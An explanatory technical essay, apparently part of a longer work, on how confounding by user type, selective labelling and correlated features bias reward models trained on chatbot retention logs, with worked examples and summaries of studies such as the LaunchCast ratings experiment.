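Lonely users may make up a larger share of the labelled training data from a companion app than from a general assistant. They may also differ from other users more in what they write than in how much. A reward model could identify them from requests for comfort or long personal disclosures, even if they sent an ordinary number of messages.

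### Who comes back

The claim that lonely users are more likely to return matters most for retention labels but has been tested the least. The closest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and was able to resurvey only 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to continue using them. Each additional unit of intensity, probably one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of continuing by 1.95. For someone with the sample's average chance of continuing, about 75%, one more unit would raise that chance to about 86%. This supports the assumption in the earlier row-counting example that heavy users are more likely to return.

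People who came mainly for companionship were about as likely to continue as everyone else (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.31), though a modest difference in either direction is possible. Disclosing more to the chatbot did not predict continued use either. But a year later, companionship users used chatbots more intensively than others with similar initial intensity. On a companion app, such users might therefore supply more rows of training data over time without being more likely to stay.

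None of this directly tests whether lonely people stay longer. The first survey included a question about loneliness as part of a well-being score, but the analysis of continued use did not include the answer. Folk and Dunn's results make the idea plausible, since feeling less connected predicted more social use later. But someone who uses chatbots more often for company could switch between several apps rather than keep returning to one.

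Only 37% of participants took part in the follow-up survey, largely because many had left the recruitment platform. People with lower well-being were more likely to return. More intensive users were less likely to, so the study lost many of the heavy users whose later behaviour would have been most informative. All participants had used Character.AI for over a month before joining, and half had used it for more than a year, so the study provides little evidence about the new users who leave within days.

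### Users who stay because the model fits their work

People also return to chatbots for reasons unrelated to companionship. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and other users access to hundreds of models, has published data on how long people keep using each model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped users by the month they started using a model, then tracked how many were active in later months.

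Most users soon left, but a few groups stayed longer. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, and the figure was similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro's June 2025 group. Later groups had substantially lower retention. For GPT-4o Mini, the July 2024 group stayed longer than all the later ones, which left quickly.

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to "workload-model fit". Some developers have a task that no earlier model could handle well or cheaply enough. When a new model can, they build their software around it, and switching becomes difficult. People who arrive later are more likely to be trying out a model that has no special advantage for them.

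This is an interpretation, because the researchers had records of when and how people used each model but not the text of their requests. Early users may have been more committed, and later ones had more models to choose from. Retention was also measured for each model separately, so a person who switched to a newer model would count as lost even if they still used OpenRouter every day.

Whatever the reason, the comparison shows how much return rates can vary between groups of users of the same model. If early users stayed because the model gave better replies, we would still need to explain why later users of that model left. The replies may have suited the early users' tasks better, but that benefit would depend on the match between user and model and would not extend to everyone else.

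Some departures were also temporary. In several groups of DeepSeek users, the active share fell and then rose again two or three months after they started, which Aubakirova and colleagues interpret as users returning after trying alternatives. A thirty-day retention label would count anyone who was away when retention was measured as lost.

OpenRouter's users include many developers, so they are not typical of people who open a chatbot app. But role-play generates almost as much text on OpenRouter as programming does, which shows that high volume can come from very different kinds of use. Removing emotional conversations from the training data would not be enough to remove the confounding, because a developer whose software calls a model every night will also return the next day after almost any reply. A reward model could learn to recognise that developer's requests just as it could learn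 to recognise a lonely user's.

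## When a predictor of return misjudges replies

A reward model that recognises requests from loyal users will predict return well, but its scores may still mislead a company that uses them to choose replies. Whether they do depends on how the chatbot chose the replies in the log and which scores the company compares.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) deals with data in which each text has one recorded outcome, just as each logged reply has one engagement label. It argues that training on such data is a causal problem because the goal is a language model whose texts cause good outcomes.

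### The outcome nobody observed

In the earlier example, a man told his chatbot about a bad day at work, received a warm reply, and came back the next evening. He might also have come back after a plain reply. Statisticians describe these possibilities with potential outcomes. *R*(warm) is 1 if he would return after a warm reply and 0 if not, and *R*(plain) is defined the same way for a plain reply. The response effect for him is *R*(warm) − *R*(plain), but the log can contain only one of the two terms. An analyst can still estimate the average response effect over many users in the same context, given three assumptions.

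Consistency means that the recorded outcome equals the potential outcome for the reply the user actually received. But "a warm reply" covers many texts, and if some please the user and others irritate him, *R*(warm) has no definite value. Return also depends on what the chatbot writes afterwards, so *R*(warm) refers to a warm reply followed by whatever that version of the chatbot would go on to write. Its value can change when the company releases a new version.

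Unconfoundedness means that, among rows with the same context, the reply a user received is unrelated to that user's potential outcomes. Choosing replies at random would guarantee this, but ordinary chat logs offer no such guarantee. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* notes that crowdsourced datasets can offer one, since the people running the task can randomly assign texts to readers.

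Overlap means that every reply being compared had some chance of being sent in the given context. If a chatbot always answers grief warmly, researchers cannot learn from its logs what effect a plain answer would have had. Overlap is practically impossible for exact wordings, because a chatbot seldom writes the same paragraph twice. The reward model therefore has to generalise from similar replies, and it is least reliable for the kinds of reply that the old chatbot hardly ever wrote.

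### Two averages over the same users

Let *u* be the type of user, *x* the context, *y* the reply, and *m*(*u*, *x*, *y*) the chance that a user of type *u* returns after receiving *y* in *x*. With enough logged data, a reward model that does not know *u* will approach

Σᵤ *P*(*u* | *x*, *y*) *m*(*u*, *x*, *y*),

which averages over the users who received that reply. To choose between replies, the company wants

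Σᵤ *P*(*u* | *x*) *m*(*u*, *x*, *y*),

which averages over everyone who reaches that context. The return rates *m* are the same in both formulas, and only the weights differ. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the weights is

*P*(*u* | *x*, *y*) / *P*(*u* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *u*, *x*) / *P*(*y* | *x*).

The two averages therefore agree if every type of user was equally likely to receive *y* in that context. They also agree if all types return at the same rate, but the last section gave good reasons to doubt that.

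The difference between devoted and casual users can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 1,000 users of each kind receive one reply each, and nothing in the reward model's input distinguishes the two groups.

| | Warm replies | Returned | Plain replies | Returned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Devoted users | 800 | 680 (85%) | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Casual users | 200 | 50 (25%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| All users | 1,000 | 730 (73%) | 1,000 | 420 (42%) |

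Warmth lowers the return rate by 5 points in each group, yet warm replies appear to be 31 points better overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The second formula weights the groups equally, because each makes up half of the users, and gives return rates of 55% for warm replies and 60% for plain ones.

The 31-point difference combines two effects. Devoted users received 80% of the warm replies and 20% of the plain ones, and their return rate is 60 points higher than that of casual users, so the difference in audience adds 0.6 × 60 = 36 points. The effect of the response itself subtracts 5 points, which leaves 31.

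A reward model that scored warm replies at 0.73 and plain ones at 0.42 would be perfectly calibrated. Its predictions would hold in further logs from the same chatbot, so testing it on held-out conversations would not expose the mistake. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, calls the general problem "Causal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. His example is a language model that writes titles for Airbnb listings. Titles containing the word "affordable" may have attracted more bookings because the listings were cheap, and a model trained on the booking records could use the word for any listing.

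### When the chatbot had only the text

The table doesn't show why devoted users received more warm replies. A person's loyalty can affect a language model's replies only through the model's input. The model computes a probability for each possible next word from that input, and the system then draws words at random according to those probabilities. When devoted users get warmer replies, the reason is usually that they write differently, and their messages are part of the input.

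This weakens the argument considerably. Suppose devoted users send 80% of the affectionate messages and casual users send 20%, and the chatbot answers 90% of affectionate messages warmly, whoever sent them. Among affectionate messages, warm and plain replies then go to the same mix of users, 80% devoted and 20% casual. At the return rates in the table, 73% of users return after a warm reply and 78% after a plain one. The reward model learns the correct difference of 5 percentage points without identifying the devoted users.

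If the chatbot chose *y* from *x* alone, then *P*(*y* | *u*, *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*), and the two averages are equal. User type affects return, but within a context it doesn't affect which reply the user gets, so it does not confound the comparison. The random draw works as a small experiment in every context. The same is true with best-of-N selection if the system ranks candidates using only the text.

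The reward model in this example will also learn that affectionate messages predict return, so it will score every reply to them highly. This does not distort its comparison of replies within the same conversation.

User confounding can return when users help choose the reply, as Chai's users did when they regenerated or edited replies. If devoted users regenerate plain replies until a warm one appears, while casual users accept the first reply, the reply that stays in the conversation depends on the user as well as on the text. The chatbot's first reply is still random given the context, so the company can restore the comparison by keeping rejected replies in the log and labelling the first reply.

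### What the reward model is not given

The argument also requires the reward model's input to include all the information that influenced the reply. Truncation can remove some of it, since a reward model may receive only the end of a conversation, as Chai's later ones did. If the chatbot's input went further back, a pet name agreed on an hour earlier could make the reply warmer without appearing in the reward model's input. People with a long shared history would then receive warmer replies than newcomers in what looked like the same context. Truncation does not cause this problem if the chatbot's input was cut at the same point.

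Nie and colleagues at Meta gave their models of user behaviour the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation history. A character's reply depends mainly on these, so a model that has them is in a much better position to judge the reply than one given only the last few messages.

Memory features are harder to deal with. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to their prompts in later conversations, and some also use account data. A company may remove this material before it trains the reward model, perhaps to protect privacy. *A Unified Framework of Policy Learning for Contextual Bandit with Confounding Bias* (2023), a theoretical paper on learning from logged decisions, gives sensitive information that may not be disclosed as an example of a hidden confounder. Removing a note that the user has chatted every night for a year would create a hidden confounder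 of this kind.

Subscriptions cause the same problem if paying users get a different chatbot. Their chatbot may use a larger model that writes longer replies, and people who pay are more likely to return for other reasons. If the company pools the rows, long replies will appear to bring people back, even when the conversations are otherwise identical. Pooling successive versions of a chatbot can also cause this problem. Chai drew its training rows from many dates and versions, and a version that ran while the app was attracting many new users would look worse than it was. In both cases, giving the reward model the chatbot version and date for each reply lets it compare replies written by the same chatbot at around the same time.

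More data of the same kind does not help if the hidden information is still missing. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) gives the example of medical records that omit a patient's finances, which may influence both the treatment and its success. The paper explains that analysts cannot use such records to evaluate even a treatment rule based only on recorded facts, unless they make further assumptions.

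In the table of warm and plain replies, half of the users received a warm reply, and 73% of those returned. Without further assumptions, the other half might all have returned after a warm reply, or none of them might have. If everyone had received one, the return rate could therefore have been anywhere from 36.5% to 86.5%. For plain replies, the range is 21% to 71%. The true values, 55% for warm replies and 60% for plain ones, lie inside these ranges, but the ranges do not show which kind of reply is better.

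*Bandits with Mean Bounds* (2020) obtains more informative ranges for a similar log, written by someone who saw the full context but recorded only part of it. The paper assumes that this person always took the best action. That might be reasonable for an expert, but a company that is still finding out which replies work cannot assume that its chatbot always chose the best one.

### Checks that miss the problem

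An analyst can try to correct the log by weighting each row by one divided by the probability of the reply that was sent, so that unlikely replies count for more. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that the usual checks on these probabilities, such as testing whether the weights average 1 as they should, miss hidden confounding.

In the table, half of all replies are warm, so an analyst who ignores user type estimates the probability of a warm reply at 0.5. To estimate what would happen if everyone received a warm reply, the analyst gives each warm row a weight of 2 and each plain row a weight of 0. The weights average 1, so they pass the check, but the estimated return rate is still 73%.

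If the system had recorded the true probabilities when it chose the replies, 0.8 for devoted users and 0.2 for casual ones, the warm rows would get weights of 1.25 and 5. The average weight would again be 1, but the estimate would fall to the correct 55%. The analyst would not need to know which users were devoted, because the recorded probability contains the relevant information. A company could use this method without giving the reward model any account data.

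The method suits a choice between a few options, such as two styles of reply, but is much less practical when each exact text counts as a separate option. The probability of any particular 100-word reply is tiny, so the weights would vary enormously and a few rows would determine the result.

### Labels that depend on the reply

Even when the chatbot draws replies at random, selective labelling can create a link between the type of reply and the type of user. Suppose 100 devoted and 100 casual users are in the same context, and half of each group gets a warm reply and half a plain one. The reply has no effect on return: devoted users return 90% of the time and casual users 30%. To avoid training on abandoned chats, the company drops every row in which the user did not answer the reply. Devoted users answer 90% of replies of either kind, while casual users answer 90% of plain replies but only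 30% of warm ones.

The company keeps 60 rows with warm replies and 90 with plain replies, and 45 rows in each group come from devoted users. The return rate is 75% after warm replies and 60% after plain ones. Warm replies appear to raise the return rate by 15 percentage points because they drove away casual users before those users could be counted.

Explicit feedback can be just as selective. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model for which the estimated share of good output was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. The strength of the bias varied by a factor of more than 28 between types of interaction. According to the paper, users leave feedback far more often when something breaks than when something delights them. Chai's star ratings were overwhelmingly positive, which suggests that the direction of the bias depends on how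 the company asks for feedback.

The correction by Wang and colleagues models satisfaction separately from the tendency to act on it. It gives a reply with no positive feedback partial credit, based on the estimated chance that the user liked it anyway. In the earlier copying example, that chance is 43% for a factual answer nobody copied and 60% for a casual reply nobody copied. This accounts for satisfied users who give no feedback, but it would not correct for different kinds of users receiving different replies.

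### Too few examples of each context

Comparing replies within a context requires several replies to that context, but almost every context in a chat log occurs only once. Even if a context did recur, distinguishing a return rate of 85% from one of 90% would take about 700 replies of each kind, by the usual standards of statistical power. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point, which is more plausible for a single reply, would take about 70,000 of each kind.

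The reward model therefore has to pool contexts that look similar, and this pooling can bring back the confounding that disappears within a single context. Suppose that devoted users always write affectionately and casual users always write curtly, and that the chatbot answers 80% of affectionate messages and 20% of curt ones warmly. The numbers are then the same as in the table, but the context now contains all the information the reward model needs. If the model attributes the full 60-point difference in return rate to the type of message, it correctly estimates that warmth lowers the return rate by 5 points. If it attributes only half of the difference to the message, it wrongly attributes 0.6 × 30 = 18 points to warmth, which then appears to raise the return rate by 18 − 5 = 13 points. To get the direction of the effect right, the model has to attribute more than 86% of the difference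 to the message.

Regularisation can encourage this kind of error. Engineers use it to stop a model memorising noise, and it works by pulling the model towards simpler patterns. In *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017) explain that regularised models designed for prediction can give badly biased estimates of effects when confounding is strong. They add that flexible models which let the effect vary between cases are especially vulnerable. They studied statistical regression rather than language models, but a reward model also learns by reducing its prediction error, and "warm replies go with return" is a much simpler pattern than a separate baseline return rate for every kind of conversation.

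Large reward models have an advantage here because they start from language models that already represent subtle differences between conversations. Whether they capture enough of the baseline to recover small response effects is an empirical question.

### Where a context-only score cancels

Suppose now that the reward model has learned the response effects correctly but also gives high scores to contexts in which people usually return. Its score has two parts,

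*s*(*x*, *y*) = *b*(*x*) + *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *b* is the same for every reply to a context and *d* differs between replies. Some uses of the score remove *b* completely.

Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N candidate replies, is the simplest case. A loyal user raises the score of every candidate equally, so the ranking doesn't change. If four candidates score 0.91, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.94, subtracting 0.85 from each still leaves the fourth on top.

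Pairwise comparison removes *b*(*x*). In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, the probability that someone prefers reply *y*₁ to *y*₂ is σ(*s*(*x*, *y*₁) − *s*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ again maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Both scores contain *b*(*x*), so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The same cancellation happens when Slingshot pairs the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one in the same context.

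Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a related result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model π_ref. The best chatbot under this objective writes reply *y* with probability

π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*s*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding *b*(*x*) to the score multiplies both the numerator and *Z*(*x*) by exp(*b*(*x*)/β), and the factor cancels. Two reward models that differ only in *b* therefore have the same ideal chatbot.

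That result describes the ideal endpoint of training, and an actual training run can behave differently. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one method that removes *b* at every step, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The system writes a group of replies to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every score in the group includes *b*, so the mean does too, and subtracting the mean removes it.

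Dividing by the group's spread magnifies small differences when a reward model barely distinguishes between replies, as with Slingshot's return predictions. If four replies score 0.801, 0.803, 0.799 and 0.801, normalisation turns the scores into 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, the same values that 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 would give. GRPO therefore removes the effect of the user's loyalty from the score, but gives a difference of 0.2 percentage points the same weight in training as one of 20, although the smaller difference may be noise. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn about this instability in *REINFORCE++*. One of their alternatives subtracts the group's mean but divides by the spread of the whole training batch, which would keep small differences small.

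Comparing replies only with each other also discards information that can be useful. *CoRPO* (2025) criticises GRPO for this in tasks with right and wrong answers, because GRPO measures a reply against the others in its group rather than against a standard of correctness. If return is the score and every reply in a group would drive the user away, the least bad one still gets a positive value.

The cancellation is also exact only on a scale where loyalty adds the same amount to every candidate's score. Reward models of the kind described earlier turn an internal number, the log-odds, into a probability. If loyalty adds a constant to the log-odds, the order of the candidates stays the same, but the gaps between their probabilities shrink as return becomes nearly certain. A difference of 0.2 in log-odds corresponds to about 5 percentage points when the chance of return is 50%, and about 1 point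 when it is 95%. Averages of raw probabilities will then give less weight to differences between replies sent to loyal users, a problem that training on the log-odds avoids.

### One reply per prompt

Some reinforcement learning methods draw a single reply to each prompt, so there is no group to compare it with. A context-only score can still cancel on average, provided that the chatbot in training writes the replies itself. Each update is proportional to the score times the gradient of log π(*y* | *x*), which is the direction that makes the reply more likely. The expected contribution of *b* is

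*b*(*x*) Σ_y π(*y* | *x*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*) = *b*(*x*) ∇Σ_y π(*y* | *x*) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the chatbot gets undue credit for a warm reply to a loyal user today, it will get equally undue credit for a plain reply to a similar user tomorrow.

Errors that cancel on average still add noise to each update. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RAFT* with a 7-billion-parameter language model. For a random fifth of the prompts, they shifted the scores of all replies to a prompt by the same amount and added separate noise to each score. Their method, which samples 32 replies per prompt and fine-tunes on the highest-scoring one, still performed well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that here sampled one reply per prompt, learned more slowly and ended with a lower true score. The separate noise may account for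 part of the damage to PPO, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shared shift.

Using one reply per prompt can work well when scores are reasonably comparable between prompts. Hu and colleagues used a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons, and their single-reply method scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, against 46.8 for GRPO with four replies per prompt. This approach is likely to work less well with return labels, because baseline return rates vary so much from user to user.

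The cancellation fails if the company trains directly on old logs. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) examine this case in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, using data in which each prompt has one reply and one rating, such as a thumbs-up. An earlier chatbot wrote the replies, with different probabilities from the chatbot in training, so the expected contribution of *b* is no longer zero. Their method therefore has to learn a separate value *V*(*x*) for each prompt and subtract it from the score.

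With the return rates from the table, the average for an affectionate message from a devoted user is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 90% = 86%. Warm replies are 1 point below this average and plain replies are 4 points above it, so training favours plain replies. If the company instead subtracts the overall return rate of 57.5%, both kinds of reply look far better than average. Training will then make the chatbot more likely to repeat whatever the log contains in such conversations, and less likely to try anything else. Richemond and colleagues show that a single constant is adequate if the correct value is the same for every prompt, which is clearly not the case for retention labels.

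### Ranking conversations against each other

A context-only score does the most direct damage when a company picks the highest-scoring conversations from its logs and trains the chatbot to imitate them. This selection compares conversations from different users, and *b* is no longer the same for all of them.

Suppose the 2,000 conversations in the table are scored accurately, so that replies to devoted users score 0.85 or 0.90 and replies to casual users score 0.25 or 0.30. If the company keeps the top half, it selects every conversation with a devoted user and none with a casual one, and 80% of the selected replies are warm, compared with 50% in the full log. The chatbot learns to write warmly even though the reward model's scores correctly reflect that warmth lowers return. Keeping only the top tenth would select the 200 plain replies to devoted users, which happen to be the better kind,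 but casual users would still contribute nothing.

Dong and colleagues considered this kind of selection under the name "global ranking". It would let them generate one reply to each prompt and keep the best of the batch, which takes fewer replies than generating many for each prompt and keeping the best of those. They mainly ranked replies within prompts because their reward model had learned from comparisons of replies to the same prompt. Such comparisons contain no information about *b*, so the model's scores for different prompts have no common scale. A model that predicts return scores all replies on the same scale, the probability of return. This makes global ranking look more legitimate, although much of the resulting ranking reflects differences between users.

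A threshold, such as the one Nie and colleagues applied to the best of several responses, has the same effect in a milder form. The value of *b* doesn't affect which response is chosen, but it does affect whether that response passes the threshold. A mediocre response in a context with a high *b* may pass while a good one in a context with a low *b* fails. The company could avoid this by requiring the best response to beat the average for its prompt by some margin.

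### What survives the cancellation

Subtracting a context-only score does not remove confounding within a context. In the table, hidden user types raise the score of warm replies from 55% to 73% and lower the score of plain replies from 60% to 42%. Because these errors depend on the reply, best-of-N would choose the warm reply every time, and pairwise training and GRPO would also favor warm replies.

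A predictor of return can also misjudge replies because users respond differently, even if the system assigns replies at random and records everything. Suppose that, in one context, a warm reply raises return by 2 points among devoted users and lowers it by 4 among casual users. Devoted users are a quarter of the people in that context, but they return to it so often that they supply 90% of the rows. The average effect of warmth is +1.4 points per row and −2.5 points per user. A reward model trained on the rows will score the warm reply higher, and best-of-N will select it for everyone in that context. The error does not cancel out, because the higher score reflects users' real responses to warmth, averaged with weights that favour devoted users.

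Giving each user equal weight would reverse the choice, and devoted users would get the reply that suits them less. To serve both groups, the reward model needs to tell them apart, from the text or from account data. It could then learn *m*(*u*, *x*, *y*) for each type of user and choose accordingly. This takes more data, since the log has to contain enough examples of both kinds of reply for each type of user.

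Subtracting an estimate of each user's loyalty from the label is not enough on its own to train a model to choose the right reply for each user. Loghmani proposes a correction of this kind, which assumes that an outcome is the sum of one part that depends on the text and other relevant features, and another that depends on the confounders. For Airbnb titles, the correction would remove the general advantage of cheap listings from the number of bookings. But "affordable" may attract guests to a cheap cabin and put them off a luxury riverside house, so the features in the first part of the sum have to include the type of property. For a chatbot, they would have to include whatever makes one user welcome a warm reply and another close the app.

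## Tests in which the right answer is known

A company cannot check its reward model against the true response effects, because its logs do not contain them. Researchers can get around this by collecting a second set of data in which what people see is chosen at random, or by taking data whose correct labels they know and adding the bias themselves. The best-known example of the first approach comes from internet radio.

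### Chosen songs and random songs

In 2006, Yahoo ran a radio service called LaunchCast. Listeners could rate songs from one to five stars, and the service used those ratings to choose what to play next. To choose well, it had to predict how listeners would rate songs they had not yet rated.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues tested whether the ratings people volunteered were a fair sample of their taste. They asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and provided a thirty-second clip of each. Over three weeks 35,786 people took part, and most of the analysis covers 5,400 who had already rated at least ten songs on the list.

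*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reports that among songs listeners had chosen to rate, one star was the most common rating and five stars the second most common. Among random songs, each higher rating was less common than the one below it, and very few songs got four or five stars. In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song in both sets, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so changes of mind do not explain the difference.

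Using data from 400 of these listeners, the team estimated how likely a listener was to have volunteered a rating for a song, depending on how many stars they would give it. The chance was 1.4% for a one-star song, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. If a listener would give one star to 600 of the songs and five stars to 30, Yahoo's database would contain, on average, about eight of the one-star ratings and seven of the five-star ratings.

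Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values are missing. If every song has the same chance of being rated, the ratings are missing completely at random, and the available ones are a fair sample. If the chance depends only on data the analyst has, the ratings are missing at random. For example, a listener might give a metal song five stars, hear more metal as a result, and rate that too. Metal is then over-represented, but the analyst has the rating that caused this and can allow for it. If the chance depends on the missing rating even after accounting for the available data, the ratings are missing not at random. This happens when people don't rate songs because they find them dull.

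LaunchCast chose songs partly from earlier ratings, so the different star counts do not settle which case applies. Marlin (2008) acknowledges in *Missing Data Problems in Machine Learning* that the counts are not conclusive by themselves. The study therefore also surveyed listeners about their rating habits. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Almost 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

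Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, attribute this pattern to the listeners' incentives. Rating songs was the only way to control the station, so people had a reason to rate both the songs they wanted to hear again and those they never wanted to hear again. Marlin and colleagues expect the bias to take a different form where the incentives differ.

These habits account for only part of the selection. Listeners said they rated hated songs nearly as often as loved ones, yet a five-star song was 16 times as likely as a one-star song to have a rating. The survey asked about songs people had heard, but the estimates cover all 1,000 songs, heard or not. Much of the selection probably happened earlier, when the service played people music similar to what they already liked. Chatbot logs also depend on whether users open the app and what they ask, which they decide before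 there is any reply to label.

### The usual test picks the wrong model

Engineers normally test a model on part of the data that they set aside before training. The 2011 paper describes an extreme case in which this test fails completely. Suppose people rate only the songs they would give five stars, and would give every other song one star. A model trained on their ratings will predict five stars for every song. It will score perfectly on the ratings set aside, which are also all five stars, but its predictions for the unrated songs will be as wrong as possible.

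The Yahoo data allowed a realistic version of this test. Marlin and colleagues trained a model on volunteered ratings, assuming that the missing ratings were missing at random, then tested it on the randomly chosen songs. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. A version that accounted for the estimated chances of a song being rated was off by 0.71. Making the first model more complex improved its fit to the volunteered ratings but slightly increased its error on the random songs.

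The improvement depended on having random ratings from the 400 listeners. When the model had to learn the chances of rating, it still beat the first model but did not come close to 0.71, even when it was pushed strongly towards the right values. It tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as two stars.

In *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data*, Hernández-Lobato, Houlsby and Ghahramani (2014) later compared six models on both kinds of rating. Their own model let the chance of a rating vary with the listener, the song and the number of stars. It was the best of the six on held-out volunteered ratings, which are the usual test, but the worst on randomly chosen songs. The simpler model from the original study, in which the chance of a rating depended only on the number of stars, came last on the volunteered ratings and first on the random ones.

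More flexible models do not always fail in this way. In *not-MIWAE* (2020), a neural network that modelled which ratings were missing filled them in with a distribution of stars closer to the ratings of randomly chosen songs than a version that did not model this. The random ratings were needed to detect both this improvement and the earlier failure.

### Users who write their own prompts

A chatbot company cannot randomly assign problems to users, as Yahoo could with songs. Users write their own prompts, so the people who judge one kind of reply may differ from those who judge another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of doctors, who ask more specialised questions than other users and are also happier with technical answers. Such data contains little evidence about how other users would judge a technical answer to a specialist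 question.

The experiment measured the damage on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared two replies to the same prompt. In one part, they chose the more helpful reply to ordinary requests, and in the other, the less harmful reply to attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The type of prompt in the original data therefore shows which criterion people used. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which reply to a provocation is more helpful.

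Because every pair of replies had both labels, the researchers could control how strongly goal and prompt type were correlated. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. In the first, half the comparisons matched a goal with its usual type of prompt, so the two were uncorrelated. The share rose in steps to 100%, as in the original dataset.

They trained three kinds of reward model on each set. The language model Llama 3 8B converted each prompt and reply into a numerical summary, which all three kinds received along with the judge's goal. None received the type of prompt.

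- The base model fed the summary and the goal into a single network.
- The multihead model first processed the text without the goal, then passed the result to one of two separate scoring parts, one for each goal.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the goal from the processed text. The rest of the model learned to make this guess fail, which was meant to remove information about the type of prompt while keeping whatever made a reply good.

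The table shows how often each model picked the preferred reply. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Matched pairs in training | Base, mismatched test | Multihead, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

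When the tie between users' goals and prompt types was complete, all three models fell below 55% on mismatched cases, and the two more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the base model. The training data contained no example of a person with one goal judging the other type of prompt, a failure of overlap that no design could make up for.

A few mismatched examples helped a lot if the model could use them. When 10% of the comparisons (3,000) were mismatched, the adversarial model recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost to the complete tie, while the base model recovered about a fifth of its own loss.

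The tie also raised the models' accuracy on matched cases. The adversarial model's accuracy on these cases rose from 66.3% with no tie to 68.4% with a complete tie. A company whose data is completely tied has only matched cases to test on, so it would see the 68.4% but not the 53.5%.

Each comparison was between two replies to the same prompt, so any tendency to score one type of prompt higher cancelled out. The models failed because people with different goals want different replies. Retention data could cause the same failure. Suppose that only lonely users ask a companion app for comfort, and that long, affectionate replies bring them back. The log then contains no data on how such a reply would affect a casual user who asks for comfort after a bad day.

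The experiment was easier than real training in one respect, because every model received the judge's goal. A company would have to infer the goal from the text or past behaviour, or ask the user. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting users' reasons for their choices and generating pairs of replies that differ in only one feature.

### Features that usually occur together

A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson when all users want the same thing, if two features of good replies usually occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. They used two of the scores, for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the quality of an answer as

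*r* = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following.

The answer with the higher *r* counted as preferred. The reward model had to learn what made an answer better from only the texts and the preferences. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, and the researchers varied how strongly the difference between the two answers on one feature correlated with their difference on the other. They then tested the model on new pairs of the same kind, and on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

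| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on pairs of the same kind | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy when the features conflicted | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on conflicting pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, while accuracy on familiar pairs fell by less than 2 points. Conflicting pairs were harder even with no correlation, probably because the features partly offset each other and left a smaller difference in quality. The correlation therefore accounts for only the further drop of 6.7 points. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

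The reason is that only conflicting pairs reveal which feature matters more. When one answer is better on both, any positive weights lead to the right choice. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in conflict is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 50% when ρ is 0 and about 14% when it is 0.9. In a set of 15,000 pairs, that means roughly 2,200 informative ones instead of 7,500.

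More data would eventually solve this problem, though it would not if goal and prompt were completely tied. But even a huge chatbot log can contain few informative rows. If nearly every affectionate message gets a warm reply and nearly every curt one gets a plain reply, most rows do little to separate the effect of warm replies from the loyalty of people who write affectionately.

### Two counts and three unknowns

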